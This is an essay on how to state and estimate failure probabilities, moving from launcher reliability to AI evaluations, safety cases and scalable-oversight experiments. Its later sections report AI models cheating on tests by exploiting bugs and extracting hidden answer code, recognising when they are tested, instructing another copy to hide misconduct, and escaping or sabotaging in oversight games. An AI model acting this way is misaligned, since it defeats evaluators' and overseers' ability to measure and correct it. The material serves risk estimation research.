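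This doesn't help an engineer who can't defend an average of 10%, but ranges and words are also hard to defend. An engineer who says "between 3% and 30%" can't explain why the lower end isn't 2%, or say exactly where "medium confidence" begins. It is often easier to work out where the decision would change. With the costs above, the operator should fly unless the chance of a fault is more than about 20%. The engineers then have to judge only whether the chance is above or below 20%, and they may agree on that even if one team says 3% and another says 15%.

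### How far new evidence would move the estimate

Experts who feel unsure of a figure often make it less precise. They round 12% to 10%, or write "fairly unlikely". *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that some experts feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly would convey more precision than is warranted. But a vaguer figure loses information without telling readers how unsure the expert is. Rounding errors also compound when figures are multiplied. An analyst who rounds three factors of 14% to 10% and then multiplies them gets 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 364.

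The alternative is to keep the best estimate and add its resilience, meaning how far new evidence would probably move it. The statement for the old rocket could read "1 in 100, and another 20 flights would hardly change it", and the one for the new rocket "1 in 100, but 20 successes would lower it to 1 in 750 and one failure would raise it to 1 in 10". Readers can see the difference without understanding second-order distributions.

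The writer has to name the evidence that could change the estimate, because a week's thought, an outside review and 20 flights could move it by very different amounts. The possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must also average to the present one. If someone says that a month's study will either halve or double her estimate of 1 in 100, she has to give doubling a probability of one-third, since ⅓ × 2% + ⅔ × 0.5% = 1%. If she thinks doubling is as likely as halving, her estimate should already be 1.25%.

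Resilience can't replace the range. An estimate may be stable because the evidence for it is good, or because nobody can get more evidence. Before the first collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, another month of thought might have left a physicist's estimate unchanged even if the argument behind it contained a mistake.

An exact figure can also mislead in conversation, because people tend to assume that a figure like "12.4%" was measured. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes Budescu and Wallsten's "congruence principle", under which the precision of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the outcome. On this view, speakers lose credibility when they give a single number for something incalculable, but can preserve it by giving a range. Keeping two digits in the calculation and publishing one digit with a range satisfies both concerns.

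### How readers take ranges and hedges

Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, and some were told in words that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

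The effects below are pooled from four of the experiments and measured relative to giving a bare number. They are in standard deviations of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Added to the number | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying it could be higher or lower | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

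In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians. In an earlier experiment, adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see the number as uncertain.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence significantly lowered trust in the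 source, by 0.12 points.

These results should reassure people who publish ranges, but it is less clear that readers use the ranges. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. In a follow-up by Kerr and colleagues with 2,309 people in Britain, one forecast of daily deaths was 591, with a range from 371 to 1,081. People who saw that range rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only 591. A writer who needs readers to notice a wide range should therefore spell out what it means for them, for example, "at the upper end, we would expect to lose a crew within ten missions".

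The experiments are also a limited guide to reliability figures because they measured trust and perceived uncertainty, not whether people made better decisions. None involved a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, for which both the estimate and its range are hard to picture. The vague sentences gave readers less information than the ranges, so the results don't show that words are worse than numbers when both convey the same amount.

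Other research gives more reasons to avoid using words alone. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people read terms for low probabilities as higher than intended, and that a conversion table helps only slightly. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites a finding that people read the same term as a higher probability when the outcome is severe. Both errors would exaggerate the risk of a rare catastrophe.

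Official definitions differ too. The IPCC defines "very unlikely" as 0–10%, while the American intelligence guidelines used in an experiment in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) define it as 5–20%. Neither scale was made for rare disasters. The IPCC's "very unlikely" would cover both a loss-of-crew risk of 1 in 270 and a core damage frequency of 1 in 25 million per reactor-year, although the first is nearly 100,000 times the second.

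### The parts of a complete statement

A reader can use a reliability figure properly only if the statement covers these points:

- Event: what counts as a failure, and what doesn't.
- Exposure unit: one flight, one demand, one hour or one year.
- Conditions: which version of the system, doing what, and where.
- Mean: the chance of failure on the next use.
- Range: its ends, and whether it is a credible interval, a confidence interval or a set of estimates. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty* advises explaining the level in plain terms as well.
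- Evidence: how much of the figure comes from the record, and how much from models or judgement.
- Omissions: known dangers that the analysis doesn't cover.
- Analysis error: the chance that the analysis is wrong, and how high the risk could be if it is.
- What would change it: how far particular results would move the figure.

### Rewriting "99.9% reliable"

Suppose a company advertises its launcher as "99.9% reliable" after 40 flights without a failure. The company doesn't define a failure or specify which missions the figure covers. Forty flights are also too few to support it. After 40 successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 7.2%. The posterior mean is 2.4% with a uniform prior and 1.2% with the Jeffreys prior. Even the lower mean is 12 times the advertised 0.1%. A launcher that fails 1 time in 50 would have a 45% chance of 40 straight successes.

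The 99.9% must therefore rest on the company's analysis. Suppose that analysis is a calculation from the failure rates of parts, and that before the first flight outside reviewers were 70% confident in it. If it is wrong, they assume that the launcher fails on 1 flight in 24, the rate in the record of older rockets that Feynman cited. The chance of 40 successes is 96% if the analysis is right and 18% if it is wrong. The probability that it is wrong therefore falls from 30% to

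(0.3 × 0.18) / (0.3 × 0.18 + 0.7 × 0.96), or about 8%.

The chance of failure on the next flight is then 0.92 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.042, which comes to about 1 in 250 before rounding. The choice of 1 in 24 hardly matters. Even the most damaging value the reviewers could have chosen, about 1 in 35, would give 1 in 228. Their confidence in the analysis matters far more:

| Confidence in the analysis before the first flight | Chance of failure on the next flight |
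|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 134 |
| 70% | 1 in 246 |
| 90% | 1 in 544 |
| 99% | 1 in 928 |

The company could replace its slogan with this:

> The current version of the launcher has about a 1 in 250 chance of failing to put its satellite into the planned orbit on its next flight to low Earth orbit. Our reviewers are 92% sure that the launcher fails on about 1 launch in 1,000, as our analysis of its parts indicates. They give an 8% chance that the analysis is wrong and the launcher fails on about 1 in 24, so their 95% credible interval runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 24. All 40 launches so far have succeeded, but that record alone rules out only failure probabilities above 7.2%, at 95% confidence. The analysis does not cover mistakes in preparing the flight software or damage during transport. One failure would raise the estimate to about 1 in 31, and 40 more successes would lower it to about 1 in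 620.

A customer planning 50 launches should also ask for the chance of at least one failure, which is about 11%. The slogan's figure would give 5%, and treating 1 in 250 as a known failure probability would give 18%. If the company has room for only one sentence, it could write, "We put the chance of failure on the next launch at about 1 in 250, and about three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that our analysis is wrong."

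## Measuring how often an AI system fails in tests

The launcher company had only 40 flights, but an AI developer can run a model 10,000 times overnight. If those trials represent real use and none of them fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people send language models (AI systems that write text) billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, that bound allows about 300,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

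When tests find no failures, developers often report the failure rate as zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's safety report on its model GPT-6 Astra, which gives 0.0% as the share of samples in which the model tried to get around an automatic reviewer. It also cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 1 in 930 on the misgrading rate. Reichherzer and colleagues write that "zero is not a rate", and readers need the number of trials to turn it into a bound.

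### Error bars on a test score

Most AI tests produce a score, such as 90% of 1,000 questions answered correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating these tests (known as evals) like any other experiment and reporting how precise the results are. The usual measure is the standard error, which describes how much the score would vary if the testers had drawn different questions of the same kind. For a score p on n independent questions, it is

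√(p(1 − p)/n).

Here that is 0.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 88.1% to 91.9%.

Questions often come in clusters, such as ten about the same document, and a model that misreads the document may get several of them wrong. If the correlation between answers in a cluster is r and each cluster has k questions, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)r). With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 1.8 points, and the 1,000 questions give only as much precision as about 270 independent ones.

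Comparing two models on the same questions can make the result more precise. Suppose a second model scores 92%. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a 95% interval for the difference from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the models might be equally good. But if they differ on only 60 questions, with the second model right on 40 and the first right on 20, counting only those disagreements narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 3.5 points, which favours the second model.

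The standard formula is unreliable for small tests and rare failures. With one failure in 50 tasks, it gives an interval for the failure probability from −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible negative values. An exact calculation gives 0.05% to 10.6%. With no failures in 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the model can never fail.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

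Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer on one try and a harmful answer on another. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 64%, so testing one answer per request didn't reveal the difference between the two models.

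Part of this rise could come from marking errors, because another AI model judged the answers. If a judge flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on 63% of the requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges make mistakes.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

Small failure probabilities on individual prompts can help predict what will happen at a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this in four steps:

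1. Draw a sample of prompts, such as 1,000, from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. For each prompt, measure the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Take the ten highest values of p and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p). Plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
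4. Extend the line to rarer prompts. Its value for the top 1 in 100,000 is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution has one of three standard shapes, and the line is right for one of them.

On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a 1 in a million chance of producing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds, and continuing at that rate gives:

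| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. But the forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second row were 1 in 30,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 310.

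Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

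The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction.

To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions. A smaller test sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Its average error was only a factor of about 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were larger.

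Jones and colleagues suggest adding error bars to the forecasts, which had none. Another approach is to change the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training AI agents (systems that carry out tasks) so that testing them on a small set of new tasks gives a better forecast of their worst case in use. Operators can plan for more predictable failures, though these may not be rarer.

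### Making failures common, then correcting the count

Another way to study a rare failure is to build a version of the model that fails often and correct for the difference. This is called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues compare a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference while it writes. Each harmful answer from this unsafe version counts as

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version)

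of a failure. Suppose the unsafe version fails 100 times in 1,000 answers, and each of those answers was 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The 100 failures count as 0.1 of a failure, so the estimate is 0.1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

The estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 answers and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method can estimate a failure probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. It needs access to the model's internals, and it can miss failures that the unsafe version rarely produces.

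Reichherzer and colleagues found a partial remedy for that last problem. In their main example, the model Qwen3-8B had extra training to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. It then failed so rarely that 2,000 runs usually contained no failures. They reversed the change that the training had made to the model's word probabilities, and exaggerated the reversal until 124 of 1,024 runs failed.

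They then worked out how fast the failure probability P was rising with the exaggeration, using the word probabilities of the 124 failures. If the logarithm of P follows a straight line, they can trace it back to the trained model:

P(trained model) = P(exaggerated model) × e^(−distance × slope).

In this example, the distance was 5.5 steps. With a slope of 1.5, 124 failures in 1,024 would imply a failure probability of about 1 in 32,000 for the trained model. With a slope of 1.7, the probability would be about 1 in 95,000, so a small error in the slope can change the estimate about threefold.

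Across 41 cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure probabilities down to a few in 100,000. The misses included one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling on the same runs was sometimes much worse. In one case, the exaggerated model never produced the kinds of failure seen in the trained model. Importance sampling then gave an estimate almost 80 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was only 31% too high. Some direct counts contained as few as five failures, so they were uncertain too. All the cases involved one model writing short pieces of code.

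*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling from the original model and devoting more samples to half-written answers that seem likely to lead to a failure. This avoids the need to build an unsafe version of the model that fails in the same ways.

### Estimating from the model's internals

Importance sampling still has to find examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that might work without such examples. They used very small models and estimated how often random input would make a model output one particular token (a word or part of a word) next. The true probabilities lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They measured these by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input, but allowed each estimation method only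 65,536 runs.

One method records the model's internal state just before it chooses a token in each run, then splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the runs. Combining the first part from each run with the second part from every other run turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial states that would produce the token being studied. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

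Importance sampling, applied here to the inputs, did better than this recombination method, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still thought estimates from a model's internals were worth pursuing, because sometimes nobody can find an input that produces the output in question. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input for a chosen output is practically impossible, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's results as random.

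The comparison had a flaw. Many of the raw estimates were zero, and before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method gave estimates that were too high.

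They also tried a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a 1 in a million event could be the last of six stages, each reached by 1 in 10 of the cases that reached the one before. This method did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The recombination method did best when underestimates counted much more heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. That bias is useful for a cautious audit, but someone who needs a mean for a further calculation would want the less biased method.

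Research on simpler networks suggests that some problems may eventually not require sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of networks with random connections directly, in some cases more than 100 times as efficiently as sampling. The method's advantage over sampling grows as the event being estimated becomes rarer. But these networks were untrained, and training could create structure that makes such calculations difficult.

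### What counts as a failure

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how the testers scored the cheating they had detected:

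| Scoring of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The interval for the standard method doesn't include either of the other two estimates. It allows for chance variation in the results, but not for different ways of interpreting them. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which made that estimate's interval extremely wide. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust.

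The same choice affects a failure probability. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, completes 900 honestly, passes 60 by cheating and fails 40. Its failure probability is 4% if cheating counts as success, 4.3% if the testers exclude those 60 attempts and 10% if cheating counts as failure. Its cheating rate is 6%. Sampling error on each figure is less than two percentage points either way, so it cannot explain the gap between 4% and 10%.

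Even with an agreed definition of failure, marking errors can distort the count of rare failures. Suppose a model fails 1 time in 10,000, and an automatic judge catches 90% of the failures but also flags 1 in 1,000 good answers. It would flag about 11 answers in 10,000, and more than nine-tenths of those would be false alarms. According to Reichherzer and colleagues, OpenAI ran a deception monitor on its o1 model's answers to 100,000 artificial prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17%. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.17% would flag the same share of answers even if the model never deceived anyone, so people have to check the flagged answers before treating the figure as a deception rate.

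Failing a test is also different from causing harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that benchmark scores measure what a model can do, which is only the source of a risk. Estimating the risk also requires estimating how many people would try to misuse the model, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage they would do.

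### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in real use. If it recognised 90% of the 10,000 trials at the start of this section as tests and never failed in those, only the other 1,000 would provide evidence about its normal behaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate would then rise from 0.03% to 0.3%.

METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but didn't report how often this happened. Any rate based on a model's written reasoning could be too low, because the model might recognise a test without mentioning it. A high rate wouldn't prove that the results were wrong, since a model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises the test. Testers need to know both how often a model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when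 it does.

The model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to hide misconduct, and was willing to report them, it would probably also detect more worrying tendencies. But METR could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. The first argument is weaker than the second, because catching obvious misconduct is limited evidence that OpenAI would catch well-hidden misconduct. A clean record from a later model could mean either that the model is safer or that the test is less informative, as in the earlier example of software that passed a million tests that were all alike.

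Wu and Hilton suggest that testers could, in principle, get around this problem by defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every situation in real use at least a tiny probability. They would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action over the whole distribution. A method based on the model's internals might give a figure above zero even if no test triggered the action. So far, researchers have used such methods only to estimate the probability that a tiny model outputs a particular single token.

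### People who search for failures

A failure probability averaged over ordinary prompts doesn't apply to someone who is trying to make the model fail. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without using any tricks. For one request, they estimated that the original wording had about a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, while the most effective rewording had a 19% chance. (The 10,000 direct samples they used as a check elsewhere could not confirm a figure as low as 1 in a million.)

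An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If a prompt works 1 time in 1,000, sending it 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one success. A failure rate per prompt doesn't account for these repeated attempts, so a more useful unit of exposure for this risk is one determined attacker with a stated number of attempts. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues don't cover attackers who adjust their prompts based on the model's answers.

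### Model changes and identical copies

One model's record may be weak evidence about the next model, just as a self-driving car's record may be weak evidence about the car after a major software change. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, only ten weeks after METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Heavy use makes up for some of this. A model with a million uses a day would have 70 million in ten weeks, and if none failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 23 million. But this bound requires someone to notice every failure, and crashes are easier to notice than plausible wrong answers or hidden sabotage.

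If a company uses a second copy of a model to check the first, both copies may fail in the same situations, like backup units that share a hidden fault. If they always fail together, the check is useless. Testers can measure the overlap by giving both copies the same cases and counting how often both fail.

That count could still miss failures that occur when copies of the model help each other. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misconduct. To estimate the chance that such a check fails, testers would have to let the copies communicate as they would in use.

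## Stating safety claims for advanced AI

Tests count failures under laboratory conditions. Before releasing a model, a developer also has to judge how likely it is to do serious harm in the outside world, and developers often publish that judgement in words rather than as a number.

### "Very low", "low" and "cannot rule out"

In July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model) rated overall alignment risk "very low". Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In September, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 "low". Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the newer model is more dangerous. The risk may have risen, Anthropic may have become less sure of its evidence, or the two labels may cover different things. Neither rating specifies a probability, a time period or an amount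 of use.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of its safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra its first model at that level for cybersecurity.

"Cannot rule out" is as consistent with a 1% chance as with a 90% chance. Whether the phrase applies depends as much on the quality of the tests as on the model, since a developer with poor tests can rule out very little. It is a sensible trigger for precautions because weak evidence then leads to more caution. But it isn't an estimate of how likely harm is, and neither is the firmer September statement, which is about what the model can do.

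### What the EU code asks for

Developers who follow the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must specify the probability and severity of harm for each large-scale risk, not just a capability level, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They may do so in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative form. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's chairs describe its safety chapter as one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their legal obligations.

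A semi-quantitative estimate puts a risk in a numbered band, as Britain's National Risk Register does. A qualitative estimate could be a phrase such as "very low probability of severe harm", but the developer would have to show how it arrived at that phrase. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the estimate should take account of risk models, tests and monitoring after release.

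OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company's practices fit the code and a California law on advanced AI. Readers of such documents can at least ask for a probability and a severity, even if the answers come in words rather than numbers.

### From scenarios to a number

Murray and colleagues, who object to treating test scores as risk, have a method for estimating risk, which they have applied most fully to cyberattacks. For each scenario, they multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

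Suppose that without AI, 200 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 1 attempt in 500 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $40 million a year. If an AI model lets each group make 100 attempts a year, and 1 in 250 succeeds, the expected damage rises to $160 million, so the model adds $120 million a year.

The hard part is estimating how much a given model changes each factor. Murray and colleagues ask experts to link test scores to the factors, for example by judging how much more often attackers would succeed with a model that solves a certain share of a set of hacking problems. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times, as it does for a nuclear plant, and the results give a probability, such as "a 20% chance that annual damage exceeds $500 million".

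A numerical forecast of damage is much easier to contradict than a forecast of "significantly more" damage. If the experts predict a tenfold rise and the next year's records show no change, the model needs revision. So far, however, Murray and colleagues have found little data on harm that AI has caused, so they can seldom compare forecasts with records.

The factors may also share a hidden cause. Suppose a model is equally likely to triple both the number of attempts and the success rate or to leave both unchanged. Each factor doubles on average, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets a fourfold rise in damage. But because the factors triple together, damage either stays the same or rises ninefold, and the correct average is fivefold. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published AI risk estimates tend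 to overlook such dependencies.

Few people are experts in both AI and a particular danger, so Murray and colleagues also try language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. This makes the estimates easier to repeat, but not more accurate where there are no human answers worth comparing them with. A language model may also be poor at estimating the dangers of models like itself.

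The method is also designed to cover loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. For loss of control, the baseline is zero, and nobody has a count of attempts to start from. Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to lack of knowledge, partly because developers train these models on data instead of designing each part. Having the computer draw more samples can't narrow a range that comes from lack of knowledge.

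### A safety case with 1 in 10,000 at the top

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues drafted one in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* for RobotCorp, a hypothetical company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

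The team divided the 1 in 10,000 among the possible causes:

| Cause of harm | Share of the limit |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Scheming here means the agent secretly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's intentions. The argument that scheming won't cause injury makes three claims: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, reviewers and automatic checks would catch harmful code, and physical limits on the robots would prevent injury if any such code got through.

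The definition of harm is better than most, but the time period makes the claim hard to check. The claim covers three months but counts harm over the whole lifetime of the products. If a robot crushes somebody in 2031 because of code the agent wrote in 2026, the claim has failed, and nobody could have known that when the three months ended.

The risk budget doesn't quite add up either. The team allocated the full 1 in 40,000 to harm that scheming causes through the robots' software. That leaves nothing for harm the agent might do directly to the company's own systems, and the draft gives no figure for such harm. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet set these allocations. They left malice and mistakes to other safety cases, and marked nearly all the evidence for the oversight leg as still to be gathered. Their list of 18 open or partly answered doubts includes the top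 figure, which has no derivation and no confidence assessment.

The 1 in 10,000 is therefore a requirement, like NASA's 1 in 270, not an estimate. Nobody could confirm it by counting, because 95% confidence would require 29,956 three-month periods without harm, or about 7,500 years of use by one company.

Working on the case still changed the imaginary company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for better controls and more evidence.

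The team had hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5, but that case relied on Google's internal oversight, which a customer doesn't get. It also concerned "severe harm", which reviewers took to mean losses of over $1 billion, and far smaller losses could bankrupt a robot maker.

### The chance that oversight fails

In the oversight leg, RobotCorp promises to catch a share E of harmful changes, but the draft gives no value for E. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure a quantity of this kind. The paper comes from Max Tegmark's group at MIT, which wants developers to calculate the probability of losing control of an AI system. The group calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton.

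They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". They then scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is higher by D points, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A gap of 400 points gives the Guard 1 chance in 11. General ability and skill at a particular game don't always rise together, so Engels and colleagues measured how one depends on the other. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability:

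| Game | The Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

These rates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the chain's success rate is the product of the rates for each check. Suppose a Guard has a 50% chance against a Houdini 400 points ahead, and both players' game skills rise point for point with general ability. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives a 76% chance of success at each step and 58% overall. Four steps of 100 points give 85% at each step but only 52% overall. Smaller steps make each check more likely to succeed, but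 beyond some number of steps the extra chances to fail outweigh that gain.

The success rates are not probabilities of keeping control of a real system. In the wargame, the models only described an escape. The hidden sabotage was often obvious to humans, and all the players were models from 2025 or earlier. The difference between tasks is more useful. In the debates, stronger models became better judges without becoming better at fooling the judge, which is what an overseer would want. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the saboteur more than the inspector, although mainly by making the sabotaged programs work.

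### Confidence in the argument

Even a safety case with no figures missing would leave open how far to trust it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. They give the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes the forecaster's record rather than the weather. A developer can make a strong claim with less confidence ("the model poses no cyber risk") or a weaker claim with more ("the chance of losses over $1 billion is below 1%").

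They then took a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. For 95% confidence in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. There are two ways to get this figure. If the doubts are independent, the confidences multiply, and 0.993^7 is about 0.95. Adding the doubts gives nearly the same answer and is safe even if they are related, since seven doubts of 0.7% can't add up to more than 5%. Longer arguments need more:

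| Confidence wanted in the whole | Needed in each of 7 parts | Needed in each of 50 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 99.86% | 99.98% |

Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach when part of the argument depends on judging future events. They suggest that separate arguments for the same claim might help, and they want outsiders to look for flaws.

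Other engineers doubt that current arguments deserve high confidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI safety cases mostly argue that a model is safe because nobody found a problem at release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and tests only add to the evidence from that process. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms what its writers wanted to conclude. They want safety cases to begin with development and continue until a system is retired. OpenAI addressed the stages before release in a September 2026 paper on safety cases for training.

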